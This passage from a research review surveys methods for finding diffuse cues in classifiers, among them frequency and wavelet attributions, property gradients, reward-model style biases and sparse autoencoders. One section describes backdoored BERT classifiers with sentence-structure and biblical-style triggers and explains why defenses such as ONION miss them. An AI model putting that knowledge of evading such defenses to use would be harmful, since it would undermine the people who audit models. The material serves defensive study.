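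In a planted-cue test, Vielhaben and colleagues added pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to every training recording of the spoken digit "zero". The trained network then classified 98% of noisy recordings as "zero", whatever digit was spoken. The only visible sign of this in the time scores was that the silent beginning and end of a recording now mattered. A careful user might have noticed that, but the frequency scores were much more informative because they were concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was strongest.

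The method also found a possible diffuse cue that nobody had planted. Time scores suggested that a network trained to sort heartbeats into five types used the sharp spike of each beat, as a cardiologist might. But for 44% of the test recordings, the highest frequency score went to frequency zero, which is the average of the whole signal. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a shortcut. This is plausible, but the score compares the recording with a flat signal at zero, so a large average can get a high score just because it makes up a large part of every recording. Adding a small constant to a whole recording would test more directly whether the network uses the average.

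*Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) extends integrated gradients in the same way to any invertible, differentiable transform, including ones with complex coefficients, and shows that the scores still add up to the change in output. In one example, a network estimates heart rate from a light sensor in a wristband. On one sample where the estimate was wrong by 27 beats per minute, the highest-scoring frequencies were unrelated to the heart.

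Removing the top 3% of frequencies changed this network's estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a heartbeat's energy is concentrated in a few frequencies but spread across nearly every time point. Removing random frequencies changed the estimate by only 9, though most of those probably contained almost no energy.

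### Wavelets

A Fourier coefficient belongs to the whole picture, so its score can't show where in the picture a frequency mattered. Wavelets are short ripples that keep some information about both. In one dimension, a single ripple $\psi$ generates the whole family,

$$\psi_{j,k}(x)=2^{j/2}\,\psi(2^jx-k)$$

where $j$ sets the scale and $k$ the position. For images there are also separate coefficients for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, apply integrated gradients to these coefficients. The method takes a trained network and an image, and returns a score for each combination of scale, position and direction. A second version uses SmoothGrad instead.

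Kasmi and colleagues measure faithfulness by adding elements to an empty input, highest-scoring first, and averaging the probability of the class along the way. This average is the insertion score, which should be high. The deletion score is the same average when the highest-scoring elements are removed first, and it should be low. Another measure, μ-fidelity, takes random sets of elements and correlates their total score with the drop in probability when they are removed. The table gives averages for four networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

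| | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion | μ-fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, pixels | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.001 | 0.228 |
| SmoothGrad, pixels | 0.149 | 0.140 | 0.009 | 0.222 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.299 | 0.107 | 0.164 |
| Integrated gradients, wavelets | 0.473 | 0.099 | 0.373 | 0.171 |
| SmoothGrad, wavelets | 0.539 | 0.153 | 0.386 | 0.213 |

The wavelet methods do much better on insertion and deletion, but they add and remove wavelet coefficients while the other methods add and remove pixels. A few coarse coefficients can restore a blurred but recognizable picture, whereas the same number of pixels may show only scattered dots. Some of the advantage could therefore come from using coefficients instead of pixels, and not from how the method ranks them. On μ-fidelity, wavelets did no better than pixels.

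Wavelet scores can also show which scales matter to a network. Kasmi and colleagues added up the scores at each scale and found that a standard ResNet relied more on fine scales than networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the image. Two earlier studies, both from 2020, scored frequencies by removing them and likewise found that robust networks depended more on low frequencies. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* adapts occlusion to frequencies, replacing one component at a time and measuring the change in output. *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* groups the frequencies of an image into 25 bands, few enough to make Shapley values practical.

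The profile of a single network is harder to interpret. Kasmi and colleagues reset a network's layers to their untrained values and recalculated the scores. The scores based on integrated gradients changed less than those based on SmoothGrad. They attribute this to a tendency of even untrained networks to favor coarse scales, so a high score for coarse scales does not prove that a network learned to depend on them.

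### The frequency content of a heatmap

It is tempting to skip the transform and look for frequencies in an ordinary heatmap. Garity and colleagues did this in the study that linked higher accuracy to lower frequencies. They computed heatmaps with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, took the Fourier transform of each heatmap, and calculated its average frequency:

$$\Lambda=\sum_\omega \omega\,\bar E(\omega)$$

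where $\bar E(\omega)$ is the share of the heatmap's energy at frequency $\omega$. At equal accuracy, this average tended to be slightly lower for transformers, which compare patches across the image, than for CNNs.

Some of the fine detail in a heatmap comes from the network's architecture. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found in *Saliency Strikes Back* that gradient-based heatmaps contain more high frequencies than heatmaps made by altering the image. A major source was max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighboring responses, so the gradient passes through one position and skips the others. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern, and replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced it. Filtering out the high frequencies hardly affected how well the gradient predicted the network's response to small changes in the image.

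The trend that Garity and colleagues found may still be real, but differences in pooling could account for some of it, especially between CNNs and transformers. Scoring the frequencies of the input only partly avoids this problem. The scores use the same gradient, but they multiply it by the input's coefficients, which are small at high frequencies in most photographs.

### Changing a named property in steps

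No standard transform has a coefficient for fur color or the age of a face. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, therefore change a named property of one image in small steps and measure the network's response. They usually edit the image with a model that follows written instructions, such as "change the fur color to black". The guidance scale controls how closely the editing model follows the instruction, and gradually raising it produces a series of pictures with progressively darker fur.

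If $I_x$ is the picture at step $x$, $X$ is the set of steps and $F$ is the classifier's output, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\nabla_XF|\big]=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\big|\nabla_xF(I_x)\big|$$

The gradient at each step comes from the outputs for neighboring pictures, so the user doesn't need access to the network's weights. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step. With only two pictures, the score is the difference between their outputs. More steps can reveal that the output changes direction. In an example from the paper, a classifier might predict a higher age as a young person's hair turns gray and a lower one again when it turns white, because some young people bleach their hair.

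Random variation in the outputs could also produce a high score, so Penzel and Denzler use a permutation test. They shuffle the outputs 10,000 times, recalculate the score each time, and call the original score significant if $p<0.01$. A smooth response usually has a lower score than its shuffled versions, because shuffling puts very different outputs next to each other. A response that alternates rapidly can have a higher score than its shuffled versions. The test can therefore detect a systematic response even when it is tiny. In one set of background edits, they measured a significant score of 0.00004. A significant score shows that the output changes systematically with the edit, but not that the property has a large effect.

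The planted cue was fur color. One network was trained on dark cats and light dogs, a second on light cats and dark dogs, and a third on ordinary pictures of both. Darkening a light dog's fur changed both biased networks' answers to match the fur, but did not change the unbiased network's answer. The scores on this picture were surprisingly close, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one. The difference was clearer across all the test pictures of dark cats with lightened fur, where the biased networks scored 0.0047 and 0.0031 and the unbiased one scored 0.0015.

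Penzel and Denzler also compared how well their property score and heatmaps predicted whether an edit would change a network's answer. For the heatmaps, they used the difference between the maps before and after the edit. On the network that had learned from dark cats, their score was right 84% of the time and the best heatmap method 68%. On the one that had learned from dark dogs, the figures were 82% and 67%. But the comparison strongly favors the property score, because the score already includes the network's outputs on the edited pictures, and those outputs show directly whether the answer changed.

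The other experiments used a wider range of networks. Four skin-lesion classifiers had learned to associate colorful patches with harmless moles. When patches were added to pictures of melanoma, their scores were between 0.0021 and 0.0053, compared with at most 0.0006 for classifiers without this bias. The patches are a localized cue, so this result provides little evidence about diffuse ones. Penzel and Denzler also tested CLIP on photographs of toy animals rotated on a turntable. It matched the elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus to their names best in side views.

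Editing a photograph may change more than the named property or produce an image unlike anything in the training data. Real photographs avoid this serious weakness. When Penzel and Denzler prompted the editing model to change only the background lightness, it sometimes left the background nearly unchanged and altered the animal, and in one case it replaced the animal. They switched to a simple formula that lightened or darkened the pixels near the edges. This also affected some of the animals, and even the unbiased network misclassified some of the dogs as cats. For an exactly defined property such as average lightness, simple arithmetic on all the pixels is probably safer than a generative model.

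### Choosing what to score

How concentrated the credit is depends on how the signal is represented, even when the network and the cue stay the same. In the test with four frequencies, Vielhaben and colleagues also divided the signals into shorter windows to see when each frequency mattered. The share of credit on the correct frequencies fell from 94% for the whole signal to 80% for windows of half its length, 67% for a quarter and 36% for a tenth. Short windows cannot separate frequencies that are close together, so the cue spread into neighboring frequencies.

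No single description of a signal works best for everything. Kechris and colleagues compared frequencies with the cepstrum, which takes the logarithm of a signal's Fourier transform and transforms it back. They measured how much the predictions changed as they removed the elements with the highest attributions. On an epilepsy data set, the cepstrum scored 0.80 and frequencies 0.14, but on a data set from silicon wafer manufacturing, the cepstrum scored 0.24 and frequencies 0.77. Kechris and colleagues leave automatic selection of the description to future work and warn that a poor choice can give maps that look clean but mislead.

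Faithfulness measures may not reveal a poor choice of wavelet either. Kasmi and colleagues tried three families of wavelets on images. One brought out edges and another textures, yet their insertion and deletion scores were identical to eight decimal places. Such a close match is surprising, since removing a coefficient changes the image differently in each family. If the scores are right, these measures can't help a user decide whether to describe a cue as an edge or a texture.

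Some cues are diffuse in all of these descriptions. Suppose a scanner adds faint, independent, normally distributed noise of equal strength to each of $n$ pixels, and a network responds to the noise's average energy, $\frac1n\sum_i x_i^2$, where $x_i$ is the noise at pixel $i$. The Fourier transform and many wavelet transforms can be scaled to preserve total energy, so the same output is $\frac1n\sum_j z_j^2$, where $z_j$ is the $j$-th coefficient. The noise has the same form after any such transform, so each coefficient gets about $1/n$ of the credit, just as each pixel did. The pink noise in the recordings of "zero" was easier to find because it was concentrated at low frequencies.

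Adding up the scores for all directions at each frequency makes a chart easier to read, but it can hide a cue too. Rotating a picture changes the direction of its waves but not their frequency, so a network that relies on the tilt of an X-ray may look the same as one that relies on fine detail. A score for a whole wave also doesn't show whether its strength or its phase mattered.

Attribution to frequencies can reveal cues the user did not anticipate. When Vielhaben and colleagues examined a network that classified speakers as male or female, they found high scores for female speakers at 18 to 20 Hz, well below the pitch of a human voice, and identified this as noise. They had to choose frequency as the description, but did not have to guess which frequencies mattered. A property gradient requires the user to name the exact property, so someone who tests an arthritis classifier for bone density,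 lightness and the hospital tag would still miss its reliance on scanner noise.

Text is difficult even to decompose into frequencies. Kasmi and colleagues note that the wavelet decomposition does not apply to text. A Fourier transform of word positions would capture how regularly words recur, which is only a small part of what makes a passage formal.

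## Style, syntax and word overlap in text classifiers

Most explanations of text classifiers score individual tokens. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) tested how well such scores reveal planted words. Some methods found the words almost every time, but planted words are much easier to find than a style.

### Planted words

The classifiers sorted short and long movie reviews by sentiment, and Wikipedia comments by toxicity. The simplest shortcut was one new token that determined the label. In a harder version, the token determined the label only if another special token was also in the text. In a third version, two tokens appeared together and their order determined the label.

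Bastings and colleagues trained BERT and LSTM classifiers on each shortcut. BERT is a transformer, which compares all the tokens of a text with one another, while an LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a text token by token. When only the planted tokens predicted the label, every classifier trained on a shortcut was right at least 99.7% of the time, while those trained on the original data were right half the time. The high accuracy must therefore have come from the planted tokens.

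These networks represent each token as a vector, so the gradient for a token is also a vector, which a method has to reduce to one number. It can take the gradient's length or multiply the gradient by the token's vector. Bastings and colleagues also tested integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a linear model to the effects of random masks, as ContextCite does. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top (first for a single token, first two for a pair), averaged over the three data sets.

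| | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times token vector | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

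The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM on two-token shortcuts. It scored about 0.5 there, which is what a method would get if it always found one of the two tokens and missed the other. Details of the calculation also mattered. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length lowered the score to about 0.4, probably because positive and negative components cancel. Integrated gradients for BERT scored 0.60 on ordered pairs with a mask token as the baseline, as in the table, but only 0.20 with padding tokens. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

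These shortcuts suit attribution well because the planted tokens do not occur in the original texts and, wherever a shortcut applies, the label depends on every token in it. Most methods still did worse when the cue grew from one token to two. A register, by contrast, consists of ordinary words, and a model may not need any particular one to detect it. Bastings and colleagues left out more abstract cues, such as syntax and the overlap between two sentences, because they doubted that a person could recognize even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

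### Word overlap between two sentences

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. A classifier can often succeed by answering "yes" whenever all the words of the hypothesis are also in the premise. If the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", this rule gives the right answer for the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" but the wrong answer for "The judge paid the actor".

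*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether classifiers follow a simple rule, that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. In MNLI, a standard training set, 2,158 examples supported this rule and only 261 contradicted it. The paper tested four classifiers of the time, including BERT, on a new set called HANS, in which this rule and two narrower versions of it often fail. The classifiers were almost always right when the rules gave the correct answer. When the rules failed, accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT did better on some sentence types, but it scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

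Overlap is a relation between two sentences, so no single word carries it. Suppose a classifier follows the rule exactly, and someone explains its answer about the judge and the actor by removing one word at a time. Removing "judge", "paid" or "actor" from the premise makes the overlap incomplete. Removing a word from the hypothesis changes nothing, because the premise still contains the rest. The heatmap therefore highlights the three main words of the premise, as it might for a classifier that understood the sentence.

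In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) looked at training examples instead. They trained BERT on 10,000 MNLI examples and used influence functions to rank them by their effect on a given answer. To check the ranking, they removed the 10% of examples that most supported an answer and retrained the classifier. Its confidence in the answer fell by 11.6 percentage points on average, whereas removing a random 10% made almost no difference.

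In one HANS example, the premise was a passive sentence about a secretary who encouraged a manager, and the hypothesis was its active version. The training examples that most supported the classifier's answer had words shared between their two halves, but nothing to do with managers or secretaries. One was a sentence paired with itself, and another paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". A reader might notice this pattern without having suspected it, although Han and colleagues already knew about the overlap rule.

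To measure the effect, they fitted a curve to the relation between each training example's influence $I_i$ and the overlap $o_i$ between its two sentences:

$$o_i\approx a+bI_i+cI_i^2$$

A large positive $c$ means that the examples with the most influence, for or against the answer, have high word overlap. The average $c$ was 0.0033 for HANS examples and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MNLI examples, so the classifier may depend on overlap much less in ordinary text than its failures on HANS suggest.

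However, $c$ was almost the same for HANS examples in which the classifier answered "no". Han and colleagues think that the classifier still detected the overlap in these cases. Influence functions may instead simply favor training examples that resemble the test example, and every HANS example has complete overlap. But $c$ fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005 when the researchers negated the hypothesis, which hardly changes the overlap, and this counts against the second explanation. They still caution that finding a cue in the most influential examples is not enough to show that the classifier used it.

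Heatmaps and influential examples agreed more on sentiment than on inference. For sentiment, training reviews that contained a test review's highest-scoring word tended to have more influence on the answer. For inference, the trend was reversed. This fits the idea that token scores are more useful when the evidence is in single words, but disagreement between two methods doesn't show which one is wrong.

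### Sentence patterns and subject areas

Unlike word overlap, a sentence pattern can stay the same even when every word changes. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) describe a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun. They tested whether language models learn to connect such patterns with subject areas.

They took facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a city is in or the genre of a book, and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. The wording was deliberately vague. For example, one prompt linked the subject to the answer only with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They then trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an openly available language model, on 21,606 such sentences. The table shows how often the largest of the three, with 13 billion parameters, gave the correct answer.

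| Prompt | From the same subject area | From another subject area |
|---|---|---|
| Wording used in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms, same pattern | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms, same pattern | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same pattern | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase, different pattern | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Changing the prompt's meaning with antonyms barely affected accuracy, but using another area's pattern cut it by more than half. The sequence of parts of speech doesn't seem to have been enough by itself, because prompts that filled it with random words didn't work. The model seems to have depended on both the pattern and reasonably familiar words.

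The vague wording also made the pattern unusually informative. The prompt didn't specify whether the answer should be a country or a genre, so it was sensible to use the pattern to tell. The experiment shows that language models can learn such a cue, but not that they would rely on it over a clearly worded question.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models on data from FlanV2, a collection of training examples in which each task uses a fixed set of prompt templates. On one sentiment task, with the templates reworded using synonyms, the score of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 fell from 0.85 in-domain to 0.48 cross-domain. GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.36, but Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 in both settings. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they do not know whether these models were trained on FlanV2.

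A more basic problem with this comparison is that a prompt counted as in-domain if the model answered its original wording correctly, and as cross-domain otherwise. A model that fails on a prompt will probably also fail when a few words are replaced with synonyms, so the scores would differ even if sentence patterns had no effect. On in-domain prompts, OLMo 2 also scored only 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with random words. By Shaib and colleagues' own criteria, this looks more like reliance on particular words than on a pattern. The evidence from their specially trained models is stronger.

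### Classifiers that respond to a style

Security researchers study classifiers that an attacker has altered to give the wrong label only when a trigger appears, such as a rare word, a sentence structure or the style of the Bible. Defenders don't know the trigger in advance, so they face much the same problem as someone looking for an unknown diffuse cue.

One common defense, ONION, looks for odd words by removing each word in turn and using a language model to judge whether the remaining text becomes more natural. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested it on BERT classifiers with word triggers. In one case, ONION reduced the share of successful attacks on short movie reviews from 100% to 61%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 92% to 79%.

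Style triggers are harder for ONION to catch, because removing one word from a passage in biblical English leaves the style intact. Leave-one-out attribution has the same problem with redundant words. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, describe style triggers as strongly resistant to ONION. They tried to repair the classifier instead of filtering its inputs, by removing some of BERT's attention heads (the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens) and then training the classifier further on clean data.

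After further training alone, a classifier with a sentence-structure trigger still labeled 41.7% of negative reviews containing the trigger as positive. Removing the attention heads that mattered least on clean data lowered this to 31.7%. With a style trigger, the best of six removal methods lowered the rate from 35.4% to 28.1%, but training at a higher learning rate without removing any heads lowered it to 28.2%. Some of the remaining errors may have nothing to do with tampering, but Chapagain and colleagues give no figure for an untampered classifier on the same rewritten reviews. None of these methods identifies the trigger.

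Style may be much easier to detect in a model's activations. Zhao and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between pairs of texts, which is 1 when their vectors point in the same direction. The average was 0.88 for clean texts, 0.89 for texts with a trigger word, and 0.99 for texts rewritten in one style. The rewritten texts formed a tight cluster even though they shared almost no words with the originals. A cue spread over a whole passage can therefore be concentrated in activation space, much as a wave spread over every pixel is concentrated at one frequency.

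The cluster may have little to do with the tampering, though. In another of the study's tests, texts with the same trigger word had an average similarity of 0.99 in the output of a tampered BERT and 0.65 in an untampered one. The figure of 0.89 in the comparison with styles suggests that the activations used there were unaffected by the tampering. If so, the cluster shows that the rewritten texts resemble one another, but not that the classifier relies on their style. Similarly, a probe can detect a cue without showing that the classifier relies on it.

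Zhao and colleagues argue that defenders could easily intercept such texts, but their main tests cover only trigger words, and they report no detection or false-alarm rates for styles. Clustering also needs several texts in the same style. If 5% of inputs are in the trigger style, only about 0.25% of all pairs contain two such texts, so the average similarity would hardly change. A defender would have to search for small groups of similar texts, and some of those groups would be harmless, such as real Bible quotations.

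### Style biases in reward models

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score. Developers use it to train language models to give answers that score highly, so a reward model that favors a style can pass that preference on. In the idealized form of this training, the language model ends up giving answer $y$ to question $x$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

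where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $R$ is the score and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move. With $\beta=0.02$, a style that adds only 0.1 to the score makes an answer about 150 times more likely relative to an equally good one without it. Real training stops well short of this, but it can turn a slight preference into a habit.

Some of these style cues are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures such biases by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. Although each exclamation mark has a location, the cue is the total number of exclamation marks.

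In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. To measure length bias, they paired wrong answers to math problems with correct ones. The correct answers came in a concise version of about 170 words and a wordy version of about 480. An older model strongly favored the wordy answers. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove this preference, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

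The reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. This is a bias about tone, but an attribution method might find it easily because the doubt is expressed in a few words at the beginning of the answer.

A harder case is the writing style of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured how typical an answer $y$ is of model $m$ by comparing $m$ with other models:

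$$\Delta s_m(x,y)=s_m(y\mid x)-\operatorname{median}_{p\neq m}\,s_p(y\mid x)$$

Here $s_m$ is the log-probability $m$ assigns to the answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The comparison matters because every model assigns high probability to common phrases. This measures a style without requiring a list of its features. The correlation with the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for some language models it was between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative. These correlations come from existing answers, so differences in quality could explain part of the effect.

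Fein and colleagues then tried to remove biases from the activations. They took the activation at the last token, which the reward model uses to compute its score, and averaged it separately over answers with and without a property. If $p$ is the direction between the two averages, scaled to length 1, the corrected activation is

$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

For the older model, this reduced the correlation between length and reward on a separate benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. Removing the directions for length, doubt and answer position together lowered the models' average accuracy on that benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%. So a property of an entire answer can be close to a single direction in one activation, but finding that direction required pairs of answers that differed in the property. The method did not work for the tendency to reward agreement with the user, because removing that direction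 also reduced agreement when the user was right. Fein and colleagues expect it not to work for the bias toward particular models' styles either.

Most of this research begins with a list of suspected biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) rewrites whole answers to change properties such as jargon and vagueness. *BiasReducer* (2026) covers length, formatting and confidence, among others. One of its tests uses pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. *RewardExplainer* (2026) comes closer to finding unknown cues. It generates possible plain-language reasons for a reward model's preference and filters them with counterfactual tests. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six possible biases, including redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language. A heatmap could not have expressed these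 biases, but the method still misses any bias that is not among the reasons it generates.

Correcting a known bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted a penalty for each token. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and it answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

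Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction to a reward model from one that moves the problem to another cue, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Training produces new answers, on which the reward model may behave differently. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none reported with enough evidence to rule out that the problem had moved. They recommend testing a corrected reward model on answers selected for scoring highly under it or produced by a model trained to do so, and measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user together.

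## Sparse autoencoders and properties of a whole passage

Fein and colleagues needed pairs of answers that differed in a style to find the direction for that style in a reward model's activations. A sparse autoencoder might not need such pairs, because it learns thousands of features without anyone specifying what to look for. If one of them represented formal register, a user could discover that a prompt was formal by reading its list of active features. But the training objective may not produce such a feature, and the way people compile the list may leave it out.

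### One token at a time

Let $x_t$ be a language model's activation at token $t$. The SAE computes a strength for each feature, which is zero or positive, and adds up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths:

$$f_t=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x_t+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x_t=W_{\text{dec}}f_t+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training minimizes

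$$\sum_t\Big[\|x_t-\hat x_t\|^2+\lambda R(f_t)\Big]$$

where $R$ penalizes active features. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features, either at each token or on average over a batch of tokens. In the studies below that train their own SAEs this way, $k$ is usually between 20 and 128, out of 16,000 to 33,000 features.

Each term in the sum depends on a single token's activation, so shuffling the activations across texts would not change the total. A transformer passes information between tokens, so $x_t$ can contain information about a property of the whole passage. But the objective gives no extra reward for representing that property with the same feature throughout the passage.

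If a sparse autoencoder can use only a fixed number of features per token, it may leave out a property of the whole passage. Suppose formal register adds the same small vector to every activation in a passage, accounting for 1% of each activation's squared length. The other 99% comes from 25 token-specific components of about 4% each, and all the components are at right angles to each other. With 20 features per token, the best reconstruction uses all 20 for token-specific components and omits register at every token, even though register is the only component the tokens share.

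An SAE might also capture register but split it across several features. It could learn one feature for nouns in formal text and another for formal connectives. A reader would then see two separate facts about words, even though the model represented formality as a single property of the passage.

### An assumption of independence

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, express the problem in terms of probability. Minimizing the loss amounts to finding the most probable features given the activations, if the squared error plays the part of a likelihood and the penalty that of a prior. Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product:

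$$P(f_1,\dots,f_T)\propto\prod_t e^{-\lambda R(f_t)}$$

Under this prior, features at different tokens are therefore independent, so knowing that one word is formal doesn't make the next word more likely to be formal. Features also follow the same distribution at every position, so the expected number of active features is the same at the start of a text as a thousand tokens later.

Lubana and colleagues also prove that if the budget is too small, some points near each other must have different sets of active features, which they call support switching. The proof assumes that the activations lie on a smooth surface that has $m$ dimensions near some point, and that the SAE reconstructs them accurately with only $K\le m$ features at a time. A fixed set of $K$ features can produce only a flat piece with $K$ dimensions, which cannot follow the surface everywhere, so the SAE has to switch to another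 set. In a passage, a state that drifts smoothly from token to token could appear in the feature lists as a series of unrelated features, each active only briefly.

They then measured how far the activations of two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, depart from these assumptions. To estimate the number of dimensions at a given position, they took the activations at that position from many texts, scaled them to length 1, averaged the squared cosine similarity over all pairs and took the reciprocal. If the activations spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, this gives $k$. The estimate rose steadily with position, but stayed almost constant when they shuffled the positions within each text. They also found that, with 500 tokens of context, up to 80% of an activation's variance lies in the space spanned by the activations before it.

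The first measurement supports the argument less directly than it seems to, because it compares different texts at the same position and would also rise if texts became more distinct as they went on. If every activation consisted of a single feature, drawn from a larger set at later positions, the estimated dimension would grow even though each token still needed only one feature. The 80% figure also needs a baseline. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 components, so 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance if it were spread evenly, and more if it were concentrated in a few directions.

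An independent prior does not prevent features from staying active across a passage, either. If formality is a large part of every activation in a passage, activating a formality feature at every token reduces the reconstruction error, whatever the prior. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much of the lasting information standard SAEs lose. Lubana and colleagues split the activations of stories into a slowly changing and a quickly changing part with equal energy. They compared each part with the SAE features, using a measure that is 1 if two representations have the same pattern of similarities between tokens. Three kinds of standard SAE scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow part and 0.54 with the fast part, so they underrepresent the slow part but still capture some of it.

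Their alternative predicts part of each activation from earlier tokens and applies an SAE only to the rest. The predicted part scored 0.75 with the slow part of the activations, and in chats it separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. But the predicted part can have any number of active features, so it does not give people a short list to read. Lubana and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may suit the deeper layers of a model. About four fifths of the way through the Llama model, the predicted part no longer dominated.

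### Rewarding features that last

Meaning usually changes slowly over a text, while grammar changes from word to word. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) builds this difference into training and reserves 20% of the features for high-level properties. The SAE reconstructs each activation twice, once from the high-level features alone and once from all features, and the loss includes both errors. This nested design comes from the earlier Matryoshka SAE.

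A further term rewards consistency between neighboring tokens. Each batch contains $N$ pairs of neighbors. If $z_t^{(i)}$ holds the high-level strengths at the later token of pair $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity, the term is

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\frac{e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_j e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(j)})}}$$

plus the same expression with the two tokens' roles exchanged. It falls when neighbors resemble each other more than they resemble tokens from other pairs. Without the denominator, the SAE could succeed by giving every token in every text the same high-level features.

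On Gemma-2-2B, the Temporal SAE lost little accuracy, explaining 75% of the variance in the activations, compared with 75% for a Matryoshka SAE and 76% for a standard one. Probes on its features were better at predicting the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, and about as good at predicting parts of speech. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) has since applied the method to reasoning, which also spans many tokens.

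None of these probes tested style or register, but a case study by Bhalla and colleagues came close to doing so. They analyzed pairs of responses in which people had chosen the less harmful one, and compared the average strength of each Temporal SAE feature in the chosen and rejected responses. Features for formal language and quotations were stronger in the rejected responses, as were those for violence and crime. This was because, when one response was harmful and the other unhelpful, people chose the unhelpful one, which was often a single irrelevant sentence. The harmful responses were longer and contained more quotations and formal language. A Matryoshka SAE instead produced features such as "specific bicycle components". The Temporal SAE helped reveal a diffuse cue that could become a shortcut, although the study did not test whether a model trained on these choices would learn it.

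The consistency term favors anything that changes slowly, so it may help capture topic more than register. A model might represent formality mainly at the scattered words that reveal it, and a feature active only at those words would count as inconsistent.

Researchers using a Temporal SAE choose in advance how many features should be slow. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) instead determine during training whether each feature is slow. They first examined standard SAEs and found that after a feature is active, the model's later activations still point partly in its direction. This effect faded more slowly in real documents than in sequences of sentences from different documents. Part of a feature's signal may therefore remain at tokens where the feature is no longer active.

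Their SAE gives each feature a memory. At each token, it computes new strengths $a_{j,t}$ as usual, updates the memory $h_{j,t}$ and reconstructs the activation from the memories of all features:

$$h_{j,t}=\lambda_jh_{j,t-1}+(1-\lambda_j)a_{j,t}$$

Training adjusts each $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 0.999. The memory takes one token to halve at 0.5 and 69 tokens at 0.99. The budget of 20 features applies only to the new strengths, so a slow feature can contribute to many tokens while counting toward the budget at only a few. This might rescue the formal vector in the earlier example.

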